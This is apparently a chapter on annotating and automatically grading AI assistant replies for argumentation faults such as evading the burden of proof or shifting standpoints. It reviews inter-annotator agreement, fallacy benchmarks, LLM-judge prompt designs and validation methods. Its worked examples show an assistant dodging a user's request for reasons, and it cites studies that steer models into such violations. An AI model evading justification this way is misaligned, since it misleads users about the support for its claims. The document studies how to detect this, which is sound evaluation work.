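| Relevance | Randolph's kappa | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | Randolph's kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | Randolph's kappa | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Contradiction | Average true positive rate | 25% | 0 for most models |
| Which side came out ahead | Fleiss's kappa | 0.29 | Not given |
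| Benefit at each turn | Spearman's correlation | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty at each turn | Spearman's correlation | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running score | Spearman's correlation | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The 0.72 for relevance is a Randolph's kappa, which Zheng and colleagues chose because violations were rare. Anna and Ben's labels show how much this measure can overstate agreement in that situation, so we can't conclude that the annotators agreed better on relevance than on commitments. The 0.59 for commitments is the more impressive result. It suggests that people can agree moderately well about what an answer commits a speaker to, even when the speaker is trying to avoid commitment.

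The annotators agreed much less about who had won. This is a good reason to ask annotators narrow questions, such as whether the assistant gave a reason for its claim, rather than asking how reasonable the reply was overall.

Contradictions are the closest thing in this study to shifted standpoints, but annotators mostly didn't flag the same answers as contradictory. Their average true positive rate was a discouraging 25%, though contradictions were rare, so this figure is based on few cases. The annotators also worked from a summary of the testimony and at most the ten latest exchanges, so they may not have seen the witness's exact earlier words. A commitment table with quotations might help.

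Zheng and colleagues checked their benefit and penalty scores by using them to predict which side the annotators thought was ahead. The predictions were correct in 74.6% of cases. But the researchers predicted each annotator's verdict from that annotator's own scores, and someone who already thought a witness was doing badly might well have called the next answer detrimental. The prediction would then succeed even if nobody else read the answer that way.

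Twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen, received the annotators' questions without examples. The larger models' agreement with the annotators on commitments was 0.10 higher on average. Models trained to reason step by step did no better than their ordinary counterparts, and were worse at recognising penalties. In its written reasoning about the coercion expert, one model first labelled his admission detrimental, but changed the label to beneficial because he had played the admission down, treating a softened admission as if it were no admission.

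These models are old by now, so 0.14 is a poor guide to what current ones can do. A more lasting lesson is that a grader can get an excellent Randolph's kappa by never finding anything, like bored Ben. This may explain some of the rows where the models seem to match or beat people. For the defence witnesses in the West Memphis Three trial, every model scored exactly 0.93 on truthfulness, as one would expect if they had all called every answer honest.

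### What raised agreement in fallacy studies

Researchers who annotate fallacies have tried several remedies for poor agreement. *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025) provided linguistic tests for its labels. *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) told annotators the type of fallacy in each argument and asked only how the argument's logic worked. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) had annotators discuss their disagreements. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) allowed a passage to have several correct labels.

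| Study | Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blodgett and colleagues | Give each of 194 clauses one of 25 fallacy labels or none | Three, trained for two weeks | Cohen's kappa of 0.69 to 0.86 between pairs |
| Robbani and colleagues | Choose one of five templates for each of 400 arguments | Two | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Find and label 20 kinds of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts | Two, with five rounds of discussion | Gamma of 0.62 for finding passages and 0.54 for labelling them |
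| Helwe and colleagues | Find and label fallacies in 200 texts | The researchers, working together | No independent labels to compare |

Gamma is a coefficient for annotators who also choose where each passage begins and ends, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Blodgett and colleagues' tests resemble the steps of the burden test. To label a slippery slope, such as the claim that allowing pet cats will lead to pet alligators, an annotator has to identify who starts the process, the first event and the resulting event. The resulting event must be a more extreme version of the first, and the argument must claim that the first indirectly causes it. A computer program had already divided the text into clauses, so annotators couldn't disagree about where a fallacy began.

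Blodgett and colleagues' kappas are the highest in the table, but most of the clauses contained no fallacy and the annotators usually agreed about those. When the researchers excluded the clauses that both annotators in a pair had left unlabelled, kappa fell to between 0.47 and 0.72. This check is sensible with 25 labels, but it doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, because excluding the 180 replies that Anna and Ben both judged sound would give them a kappa of −0.43. Agreement on violations is a better measure for yes-or-no questions.

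The tests also changed what annotators looked for. An early version of the scheme included the straw man, but annotators couldn't recognise one without knowing the opponent's real position. Blodgett and colleagues therefore narrowed the label to "straw man generalization", which annotators can identify with little outside knowledge. This made the annotation more reliable, but the scheme no longer covers the ordinary straw man. Coders of assistant chats can keep the broader label because they have the user's own words.

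Giving annotators less to decide didn't guarantee good agreement. Robbani and colleagues call their alpha of 0.54 high, although it is well below the 0.70 that Spooren and Degand want. Alpha ranged from 0.65 for false causality to 0.36 for faulty generalisation. In 60% of the disagreements about faulty generalisation, one annotator had chosen a template and the other had decided that none fitted. A "cannot tell" option could cause the same kind of disagreement. The templates also worked less well on 60 arguments from other datasets, where alpha was 0.45 and the share of arguments that fitted a template fell from about 80% to about 60%.

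Merging labels can help more. Spooren and Degand, both experienced coders, classified how Dutch speakers used the word *want* ("because"). With six categories and 20 fragments of conversation, their kappa was 0.38. After they reduced the categories to three, it rose to 0.60 on 50 new fragments. Their agreement on another question, for which they don't mention reducing the categories, hardly changed (0.62, then 0.58), so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Van Enschot and colleagues cite a study of how sentences relate to each other, in which annotators agreed on more than 90% of cases when choosing among four broad relations, but on only 39% to 53% when choosing among the finest subdivisions.

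Whether merging labels is worthwhile depends on what information is lost. A single label, "evasive", would probably raise agreement on T5, but a developer reading the results would no longer know which fault to fix. The coding sheet's single field for shifted and evaded burdens of proof loses much less information.

An alternative is to keep the labels but replace the choice among them with a series of yes-or-no questions. Van Enschot and colleagues suggest this for a study in which coders had to choose among fifteen kinds of remark that literary critics make about novels. The coding sheet for assistant replies already works this way, but simple questions don't guarantee agreement, because some faults are harder to recognise than others. Helwe and colleagues report that in one earlier study, annotators looked for a single kind of fallacy at a time and still had a kappa of only 0.515. In another,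 where annotators looked only for personal attacks, kappa was 0.79.

Ramponi and colleagues' two annotators labelled 60 posts, then 120, 180, 360 and 720. After each round, they discussed their differences, corrected mistakes and updated the guidelines. The work took about 380 hours. In later rounds, they agreed more before discussion, which suggests that they had learned to apply the guidelines in the same way. After discussion, however, gamma for labels stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 in every round, so they had nearly reached the limit of what discussion could settle.

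The final figures come from people who had discussed the disputed posts. A new annotator with only the written guidelines might agree with them less. Anna and Ben should therefore calculate their coefficients from the labels they gave before any discussion, even if they later use the corrected ones.

Ramponi and colleagues measured agreement on "evading the burden of proof" (gamma = 0.43) and "strawman" (gamma = 0.56). Despite their names, neither label fully matches what someone coding assistants' replies needs. Annotators applied the first whenever a post advanced a position without support, as if it were self-evident. Under Rule 2 that isn't yet a violation, because nobody has asked the author for a reason. The second label covers distortions of an opponent's argument, so its gamma doesn't measure agreement on whether assistants have changed their own claims. None of these studies based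 its labels on the ten rules, so none of their coefficients can be used as the reliability of a pragma-dialectical coding scheme.

Annotators can also agree because they are measuring something too easy. Van Enschot and colleagues mention researchers who identified sarcasm by looking for phrases such as "Yeah right". Anyone can find those phrases reliably, but most sarcasm doesn't contain them. Similarly, an annotator who looked only for "Can you show otherwise?" would be very consistent but miss T3.

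### Errors and legitimate disagreements

Anna and Ben's twelve disagreements don't all have the same cause. Spooren and Degand distinguish coding errors from real ambiguity. In one fragment, a speaker explained that when you use a mobile phone abroad, you pay for the call up to the border and the people at home pay for the rest. One coder read this as a general rule and the other as an action. After discussion, both thought the general rule much more likely, so the disagreement came from a coding error.

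In another fragment, a speaker said, roughly, "I don't know exactly where it is, mind you." One coder labelled this an opinion because "mind you" gives the speaker's point of view. The other labelled it a fact, like other statements about what people know, because the speaker reports not knowing something. Both choices were defensible, so more careful coding would not have settled the disagreement.

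The database exchange could produce both kinds of disagreement. If Anna thinks "As I said" at T5 is a fair reminder because she has forgotten that the assistant never called A dependable before, she has made an error that the commitment table will show. If the chat had ended at T3, though, she and Ben could legitimately disagree about whether the user had expressed any doubt.

Some disagreements come from gaps in the instructions. Ben may accept "There are plenty of benchmarks online" as a reason while Anna doesn't, because the manual has no rule on whether a source must be named. Discussing that one reply won't prevent the same disagreement on the next, so the designer has to add a rule and have the annotators recode the replies it affects, preferably testing it on new replies as well.

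Disagreements are easier to sort if annotators write down the words that decided their answer, as the coding sheet requires. Anna and Ben can then compare quotations before they try to persuade each other. If one of them overlooked a turn, they correct the label. If they read the same words differently, and neither can point to anything in the transcript or manual that rules out the other's reading, they should keep both labels. Otherwise the more stubborn annotator tends to win, and the final data make the replies look less ambiguous than they were.

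Helwe and colleagues allow for such cases in their answer key. They discuss the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. A reader can call this false causality if the last victory has no effect on the next, or causal oversimplification if it has some effect but other things matter too. The key accepts either label. It can also list "no fallacy" as an acceptable answer, in which case leaving the passage unlabeled doesn't count as an error. The key gives at least two acceptable labels for 65 passages.

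To test this key, Helwe and colleagues asked four other people to annotate 20 of the texts. With the most detailed labels, their average F1 score against the key was only 0.19. When one person's annotations served as the key for the other three, the averages fell to between 0.09 and 0.14. Helwe and colleagues take this as a sign that their key is better, but a key that accepts several answers is also easier to match. The average was 0.75 when the question was only whether a passage was fallacious, so people noticed similar problems but gave them different names.

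Accepting every disagreement would be as bad as forcing a consensus, because errors and gaps in the manual would be mistaken for differences of opinion. With only two annotators, it's also hard to tell how common each reading is, so a few more people could label the disputed replies without seeing the first two verdicts. If nine out of ten agree with Anna, Ben's reading was probably a slip or unusual. If they split evenly, the reply is probably unclear, and it would be unfair to count it as a plain violation or to mark down a grader for either answer.

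The annotators' sympathies may also affect whether they agree. Zheng and colleagues cite *Did they answer?* (Ferracane and others, 2021) on how subjective it is to identify insincere answers in congressional hearings. Zheng's own annotators sometimes based their verdict on who was ahead on emotion, and the turn-by-turn scores predicted those verdicts less well than verdicts based on logical argument. An annotator who dislikes chatbots could read T3 as a brush-off, while an enthusiast could read it as an invitation to look at the evidence. Hiding the assistant's name would remove some of this bias, though not a general dislike of chatbots.

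A first reliability test for the two faults would need far more violations than the eight that Anna and Ben both marked. At a rate of 7%, each annotator would have to read about 1,400 disputed replies to mark 100. Selecting replies that look suspicious, for example because a user's request for reasons went unanswered, would reduce the reading. But violations would be more common in such a sample, and Cohen's kappa could rise for that reason alone. The researchers should add a random sample of ordinary replies and report the two sets of figures separately. The random sample would also include violations that the selection missed because they don't look suspicious.

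## Building an automated grader

An annotator has to read about 1,400 disputed replies to find 100 violations, and an automated grader could do most of that reading. The grader is usually a language model with written instructions, and its designer has to decide how much of the annotators' procedure to spell out. The table compares three designs, starting with the least detailed.

| Design | Input | Steps | Output | Typical failure |
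|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing the rules | The ten rules and the reply, preferably with the conversation before it | The model reads everything and answers once | A rule and a short explanation | The model names a rule although the reply breaks none, or picks a rule that merely sounds right |
| Separate questions for each rule | The conversation and one fault to look for | The model finds the claim, the user's doubt and the assistant's response, then gives a verdict; the program repeats this for the next fault | Yes, no, cannot tell or not applicable for each fault, with quotations | One early mistake, such as overlooking the user's doubt, decides the verdict |
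| Commitment tracker | The conversation, one turn at a time | The model labels each move and updates both parties' commitments; the program checks each reply against a list of permissible ones | A table of commitments and a list of flagged turns | A mislabelled move corrupts the table for all later turns |

A grader's design affects which faults it catches in T5 of the database exchange, "As I said, A is a dependable choice". The reply ignores a request for reasons and also shifts the standpoint. If a grader of the first kind may name only one rule, it has to leave out one of these faults. A tracker that looks only at the type of move may miss both.

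### Prompting with the ten rules

The first design requires the fewest resources and has been tested most directly. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, collected 43 examples of fallacies from a text by van Eemeren and Grootendorst and wrote a near-copy of each. For instance, "He just says so because he wants to be elected" became "She only agrees with that because she wants to win their approval." They recorded which rule each of the 86 items violates and why.

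Three prompts were tested on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The basic prompt told the model that it was the world's leading expert on pragma-dialectics and asked which rule a sentence violated. The second added the ten rules with their definitions. The third contained an example sentence with an explanation of the rule it broke. An answer counted as correct only if both the rule and the reasoning were right.

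| Model | Prompt | All 86 items | Rule 2 (8 items) | Rule 3 (6 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Basic | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | With the rules | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | With a worked example | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | With the rules | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | With a worked example | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
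| GPT-4o | With the rules | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | With a worked example | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Adding the rules made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less accurate overall but made GPT-4o more accurate. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the extra information confuses the models more than it helps them, which fits the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not GPT-4o.

For Rule 3, by contrast, no model identified any violations with the basic prompt, but all three identified some once the prompt included the rules. This may partly be because they used the label more freely. With the rules in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 misclassified all the violations of Rule 8, the Argument Scheme Rule, as violations of Rule 3 or Rule 7. Even with worked examples, when the models misclassified a Rule 5 violation, they usually labeled it a Rule 3 violation, apparently because they associate anything like a straw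 man with Rule 3. A grader that overused Rule 3 in this way would report too many shifted standpoints.

Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz also used part of LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 fallacies mainly from student quiz websites. They kept the types they could assign to a single rule, such as false causality (Rule 8) and personal attacks (Rule 1). None belonged to Rule 2 or Rule 3. Although each prompt now contained two worked examples, accuracy was only 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had recognised every textbook violation of Rule 1, but scored 0.02 on LOGIC's personal attacks.

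Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz suggest that the attacks in LOGIC are subtler, and some of them are. "Students who want cell phones in school have no idea what they're talking about" is milder than calling someone a crook. The answer key may also be partly to blame. It puts appeals to emotion under Rule 1, including "If you love your family, you'll buy this new stealth security system." Yet they put a similar appeal, to parents who want a safe neighbourhood, under Rule 4. They would have marked a model wrong for choosing Rule 4 for the security system, even though that answer is reasonable.

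### What the textbook test can show

There are only eight items for Rule 2 and six for Rule 3, and half of them are near-copies of the others, so they amount to four and three different examples. All the scores for these rules are consistent with models always getting both members of a pair right or both wrong. GPT-4's drop from 0.75 to 0.25 on Rule 2 could therefore come from just two textbook examples.

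The items were also isolated sentences. A textbook sentence such as "You can prove me wrong" shows the fault on its own, but T3 and T5 would look harmless without the turns before them.

GPT-4o's 0.86 is the most encouraging figure, but the worked examples in the prompts make it hard to interpret. In the published sample prompt, the example and the sentence to classify are both veiled threats that break Rule 1. The description of the LOGIC prompts also implies that the examples broke the same rule as the item. If all the prompts were built this way, whoever wrote them had to know the right answers first, and those answers aren't available when grading new replies. The models can't simply have copied the rule from the examples, though, or they would have done far better on LOGIC.

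Some of the arithmetic is also wrong, though not by enough to turn a poor result into a good one. The table of LOGIC items gives a total of 197, but its rows add up to 167, and the results by type leave out the 19 circular arguments. For GPT-3.5 with the rules, the scores for the individual rules imply an overall accuracy of about 0.07, not 0.12.

All three models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current ones. Other research on fallacies also uses older models. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and it measures how well models resist fallacious arguments, not whether they can detect them. The accuracies from 2025 are therefore a poor reason to reject the first design today. But a repeat with a newer model would need a better test, mainly because every item in this one broke a rule, and the prompt asked which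 rule the sentence violated. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz thus measured whether models can name a fallacy once they know there is one. A grader must also decide whether there is one, which is harder.

### Naming a fallacy and detecting one

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) shows how far recognising a type of argument can differ from judging whether it is fallacious. A climate argument that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host both appeal to authority, but only the second is a fallacy. To distinguish them, a detector has to judge whether the authority is qualified. Singh and colleagues suspected that detectors recognise the appeal to authority without making that judgement.

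Existing test sets couldn't reveal this because they contain few sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Two annotators found only three such arguments in a sample of 183 supposedly sound items from four of these sets. The rest were mostly off-topic remarks, bare opinions, and kinds of argument that no fallacy label covers.

Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing arguments. For each fallacy, it wrote a sound argument on the same topic that used the same kind of reasoning correctly, and another argument that used a different kind of reasoning. A classifier trained on crowd workers' comments wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound items in its original test set and 58.9% of the new sound arguments that resembled the fallacies. When an argument used a different kind of reasoning, the classifier gave it the label for that kind 85.9% of the time and the original fallacy's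 label 0.4% of the time. So it had learned to recognise kinds of reasoning and treated them as fallacies whether or not the arguer used them properly. Three language models not trained on these datasets showed the same pattern.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the 58.9% figure depends on how the language model wrote the arguments. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable because the same process produced both.

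In the burden test, a question that evades the burden of proof can look like one that clarifies the claim. A grader may learn that an assistant breaks Rule 2 whenever it answers "Why?" with a question. It would then catch T3, but it would also flag "Fastest at reading or at writing?", which the assistant may need to ask before it can defend its claim. Telling the grader to be careful probably won't prevent this, so the instructions have to make it check what the question is for.

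### Asking about one fault at a time

The second design turns the annotators' steps into a prompt for each fault. This one covers the burden of proof:

> Read the conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Judge only the assistant's reply marked TARGET, using the turns before it. You may also use the user's next message, but only to work out what the user meant.
>
> Does the TARGET reply shift or evade the burden of proof? Answer these questions in order and quote the words that decide each answer.
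>
> 1. Which of the assistant's claims or reasons has the user doubted or asked it to defend? If there is none, answer NOT APPLICABLE and stop. If the user may only have wanted information, answer CANNOT TELL, say what is missing and stop.
> 2. Had the assistant already defended or withdrawn that claim? If so, and the user has raised no new doubt, answer NOT APPLICABLE and stop.
> 3. Does the TARGET reply withdraw the claim or give a reason for it, even a weak one? If so, answer NO and stop. Calling the claim obvious or vouching for it is not a reason.
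> 4. Does the reply ask for information the assistant needs before it can defend the claim? If so, answer NO, add CHECK NEXT REPLY and stop.
> 5. Does the reply correctly explain why the assistant does not have to defend the claim, or does not have to yet? For example, the user may have agreed to take the claim as given, or may have a claim of their own to defend first. If so, answer NO and stop.
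> 6. Otherwise, answer YES and describe what the reply does instead of defending the claim.
>
> Many replies contain no fault. Do not judge whether the claim is true, whether the reason is good or whether the reply is polite.

A grader that followed these instructions should answer YES for T3. Question 4 separates T3 from the fair question about reading and writing, because the assistant can defend its claim without knowing which benchmarks the user has seen. The prompt is a sketch, and nobody has measured how well it works.

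A second prompt would present the four-step test for shifted standpoints as questions in the same way. The program should run the two prompts separately so that a "yes" in one doesn't influence the answers in the other.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work into steps helps. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested seven ways of prompting models to name fallacies in seven datasets. Two used a single prompt, with or without definitions. The other five spread the task over two or three rounds, for instance by asking the model to summarise the text, then analyse it, then choose a label. On Reddit comments, the small model Qwen2.5 14B's best macro-F1 rose from 68 with a single prompt to 77 with multiple rounds, while GPT-4's rose only from 79 to 81. The comparison slightly favours the multi-round prompts because it sets the best of five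 against the best of two.

The kind of step also mattered. On average, the prompt that began with a summary ranked best. The worst prompt made the model extract the premises and conclusion and decide whether the premises entailed the conclusion. That isn't surprising, since good everyday arguments rarely entail their conclusions. Definitions made little difference on average, so Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz's mixed results with the ten rules aren't unusual. More rounds also gave the models more chances to fail. The prompt that began with a summary failed in 12% of cases, and the single prompt with definitions in 4%.

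### Whether a model can answer the small questions

A grader of the second kind is only as accurate as its answers to simple questions like "Does the reply give a reason for the claim?" De Wynter and Yuan (2025) asked models almost exactly this question in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*.

De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates. People argued against ChatGPT in 10 and against GPT-4 Turbo in 28, and models argued with each other in the remaining 13. In the last two groups, the models followed the rules of a formal dialogue game. The original rules made GPT-4 Turbo challenge the user's statements point by point, so de Wynter and Yuan limited its questions and added rules for conceding. After these changes, 11% of the people who argued with it said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who argued with ordinary ChatGPT.

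Five professional annotators then judged, among other things, whether each argument came with reasons, whether these were relevant, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the same. The annotators agreed very well with each other. Their weighted kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as smaller disagreements) averaged 0.86. The model that agreed with them most averaged about 0.3.

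When asked whether the speaker had given any reasons, the annotators usually answered yes, while all four models most often answered no. A grader with this tendency would often wrongly mark assistants' replies as evasive. The models were also less consistent, choosing the debater whose arguments they scored highest as the winner in only 55% of debates on average, compared with 73% for the annotators.

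The low agreement is clear, but it doesn't fully support De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that the models can sustain a debate without understanding it. They deliberately used different models for judging and debating, so they didn't show that any one model debates well and judges badly. The judges also had to pick out the arguments in each turn before scoring them, so a judge could disagree with the annotators just because it had picked out a different argument. A grader could avoid this problem by receiving the claim as an exact quotation.

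Zheng and colleagues' finding that models did poorly on courtroom answers supports the same conclusion, but it too comes from older models. Newer work suggests that training can improve how models interpret what speakers mean. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. After training, Qwen3-14B came within one percentage point of estimated human performance on three tests of implied meaning.

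The same comparison would be useful at T3. An assistant that meant to offer a reason could easily have said, "I've never seen a benchmark where it loses." It asked the user instead, so it was more likely demanding disproof. But the training used short, self-contained situations, so the results don't show that the models can follow a dispute over twenty turns. Long disputes are probably harder, since models that ranked the arguments in a debate did worse when the text was longer or the order of the discussion was disrupted (*Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, 2025).

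### Tracking commitments automatically

A tracker keeps the commitment table up to date, so the grader doesn't have to search forty messages for T1. Robinson and colleagues built such a tracker into PERSUASIO, a platform where people and language models debate under a version of Prakken's rules.

After each turn, a model labels every sentence as one of the six moves. Further calls to the model then update the commitments:

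- For a claim or a reason, the model checks whether the speaker is already committed to something equivalent. If not, the program adds it.
- For a concession, the model checks which of the opponent's claims the speaker has accepted. Accepting the opponent's first claim ends the debate.
- For a retraction, the model identifies the withdrawn commitments and the program deletes them. Withdrawing one's own first claim also ends the debate.

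A designer can test each of these calls separately, which is an advantage over a single long prompt. PERSUASIO uses its list of permissible replies to guide what debaters say, but a grader could use the list to flag turns. However, the list would miss T5 and flag fair clarifying questions, as Prakken's list would.

The labels aren't reliable enough yet. Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium on 60 sentences, with up to ten of each type, and ran each sentence 20 times. Macro-F1 was 0.60–0.62 for all three models. For GPT-4o it rose to 0.76–0.78 without the "why" sentences and 0.72–0.76 without the "question" sentences, so the models were mainly confusing these two types.

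The instructions may have contributed to the confusion. Under one, the model had to label any request for a justification "why". Under another, it had to use "why" only for sentences containing that word and "question" for all other questions. By the second instruction, "What makes it the fastest?" wouldn't count as a challenge, so the tracker would record no request for reasons and wouldn't flag the assistant for ignoring the user.

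About two thirds of the labels were correct. If errors were independent, a tracker this accurate would label all five turns of the database exchange correctly about one time in eight, even if each turn had only one sentence. This estimate is rough, because real chats probably contain more plain claims and fewer confusing questions than the test did. Robinson and colleagues tested only the labels, so the accuracy of the commitment updates is unknown.

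### Why winning is a poor measure

PERSUASIO also uses the commitments to decide who wins. Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates about government intervention in Britain, with 13 students debating nine set-ups of the three models. A debater won if the opponent conceded or withdrew their first claim. Separately, crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons of how persuasive speakers were in short excerpts.

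The crowdworkers found all nine model set-ups more persuasive than every student, but in the formal ranking a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database of earlier arguments fell from first place in the crowdworkers' ranking to thirteenth in the formal one. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well.

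There are good reasons to doubt that the formal ranking measures how well a model argues. A model lost only if it labelled something it had said as a concession or withdrawal, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be less prone to concede. A debater that answered every "Why?" with "Can you show otherwise?" and never conceded or withdrew anything could not lose, even though it would be breaking Rule 2 in every turn. The crowdworkers also saw only four consecutive turns from each debate, while the formal result depended on the whole debate, which may explain some of the gap.

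The crowdworkers hardly agreed either, with an alpha of 0.188. Robinson and colleagues argue that persuasiveness is subjective and that the overall rankings barely changed between, for example, men and women. That is a fair defence of rankings that average thousands of judgements, but a grader has to label one reply at a time, so its questions shouldn't include "Which speaker was more persuasive?"

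### Leaving the decision to a person

A tracker can also propose problems and let a person decide whether they are real. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system that does this for experts who want to set out what they know about a subject. A language model records the expert's statements as commitments or denials. When some of these seem incompatible, the model proposes a "tension", and the expert can withdraw a statement, refine it, or reject the objection. Each item has its own entry in a public log, so anyone can trace who said what and when it changed.

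Allen tested the system in a single session with an expert who had helped edit a technical standard for recording where data comes from. From a 350-word section of the standard, the model extracted ten commitments and raised seven challenges. Six of the challenges matched difficulties that the standard's designers had documented. The expert withdrew a claim that one term was enough for a certain purpose and replaced it with a claim that further terms were needed. The log shows the withdrawal and the replacement separately, which is what an annotator needs to tell an open retraction from a shifted standpoint.

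For grading, the roles would change so that the system tracks the assistant's commitments and an annotator accepts or rejects the suspected violations. A false alarm would take the annotator a minute to reject. A violation that the model missed would be a bigger problem, because nobody would know to look for it. Allen acknowledges this weakness and leaves it to future work. Looking for tensions would also miss T5, as would any search for contradictions.

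The most promising grader probably combines the second and third designs. A tracker would record the assistant's claims in their exact words and list the user's unanswered requests for reasons. It wouldn't give verdicts, so it wouldn't need to distinguish "why" from "question". Whenever the assistant replied while a request was unanswered, the program would run the two prompts on that reply with the relevant quotations. An annotator would check every "yes" and some of the replies that the program had passed or never examined. Nobody has tested this combination on assistants' replies, and it would still depend on the model correctly classifying "What makes it the fastest?" as a request for reasons.

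## Validating the grader and using its scores

The designer of a two-prompt tracker has to test it on replies that people have already labelled. The test measures sensitivity, the share of violations the tracker flags, and specificity, the share of sound replies it passes. Both depend heavily on which replies are in the test.

### Choosing the test replies

The test should start with real exchanges, because invented violations may not resemble the ones assistants commit. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined test conversations with a company's food-ordering assistant. People found 23 defects in 100 conversations that the automated check had passed without a flag. The check could only fail a conversation if the assistant crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule, so this result is little evidence of what the model judge had detected. In a set of 220 conversations, the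 judge wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the basket or the confirmation of the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no better category. The study is small, but it gives a good reason to validate the output that people will actually use, with a separate field for each fault.

A sample of real exchanges will contain few violations, so the designer also needs constructed exchanges and should report the results for the two sets separately. The most useful constructed exchanges are minimal pairs, two exchanges that differ only in that one contains a violation.

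| What changes | Version with the fault | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| The reply to "Why the fastest?" | "Have you seen a benchmark where it loses?" | "I've never seen a benchmark where it loses." |
| What the user said before the assistant replied, "Can you show me a test?" | "Why is A the fastest?" | "B loses data." |
| What the assistant claimed before it said, "As I said, A is a dependable choice" | "A is the fastest." | "A is a dependable choice." |

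Suppose two versions of a conversation end in the same reply, but the earlier turns differ so that the reply breaks a discussion rule in only one version. A grader that ignores the earlier turns must get one version wrong. The designer should count the pair as correct only if the grader gets both versions right. A grader that flagged every reply would be right about half of the replies but none of the pairs.

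In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested model judges on edited answers. They warn that rewriting an answer in an emotional tone may also have made it less clear. A second person should therefore check each minimal pair for unintended changes. Judges also sometimes change their verdict when they receive the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after an edit. The same correction would work for minimal pairs.

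The test also needs many legitimate replies that resemble violations, such as necessary clarifying questions, open retractions and requests that users support claims they have made. Singh and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged most of the sound arguments that resembled fallacies, and it would have looked much better on a test without such arguments. But these legitimate replies are more common in the test than in ordinary chats, so the designer has to estimate specificity from a random sample of real replies.

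Annotators shouldn't know which assistant wrote a reply, which version of a pair someone edited, or what the grader decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the model judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict makes people more likely to agree with it, so the judge may look more accurate than it is.

The final figures should come from a held-out set that nobody has used to improve the prompts. Replies from the same chat should each stay together on one side of the split, as should both versions of a pair, or the designer will have tuned the prompts on near-copies of the test. The held-out set should also include one whole subject and one whole assistant, because a grader that does well on familiar material may do worse on other material. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ranked 21 model judges on three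 benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and twentieth on another.

Finally, the designer should give the same model the same transcripts and simply ask, "Does this reply dodge the challenge?" If this works as well as the prompts based on pragma-dialectics, the theory provides names for the faults but doesn't make the grader more accurate. The theory ought to help most with look-alikes, mixed disputes, and replies that seem to answer the question while defending a different claim.

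Two hundred replies may be too few to compare the detailed prompts with the plain question. Suppose that only the detailed prompts are right about 14 of them and only the plain question is right about 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. The detailed prompts might also do better only because they divide the work into steps, so a fair comparison would include a third prompt that has steps but doesn't use the theory.

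### Violations written to order

Language models can write violations on request. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DebateMix with ten debating styles, including "burden of proof shift" and "straw man reframing". They produced these styles either by instructing the model in the prompt or by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations while it writes.

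The instruction for shifting the burden of proof tells the model to challenge its opponent to disprove its assertion, and suggests phrases to use. One resulting reply begins, "I'd like to shift the burden of proof to my opponent." A real assistant is unlikely to announce the shift this way, so a grader could catch this reply by recognising a few words and still miss T3.

The model in this example also had no opponent. It was asked whether governments may restrict speech to stop misinformation, and nobody had made a claim or asked it to defend one. The reply is written like a violation, but it isn't one because there was no dispute.

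Steering avoids putting the suggested phrases in the prompt, but the violations it produces may not be subtle. Oozeer and colleagues looked for the strongest steering that left the text coherent, because they wanted the style to be as visible as possible. A test of the grader needs violations that are hard to notice, so it should use much weaker steering.

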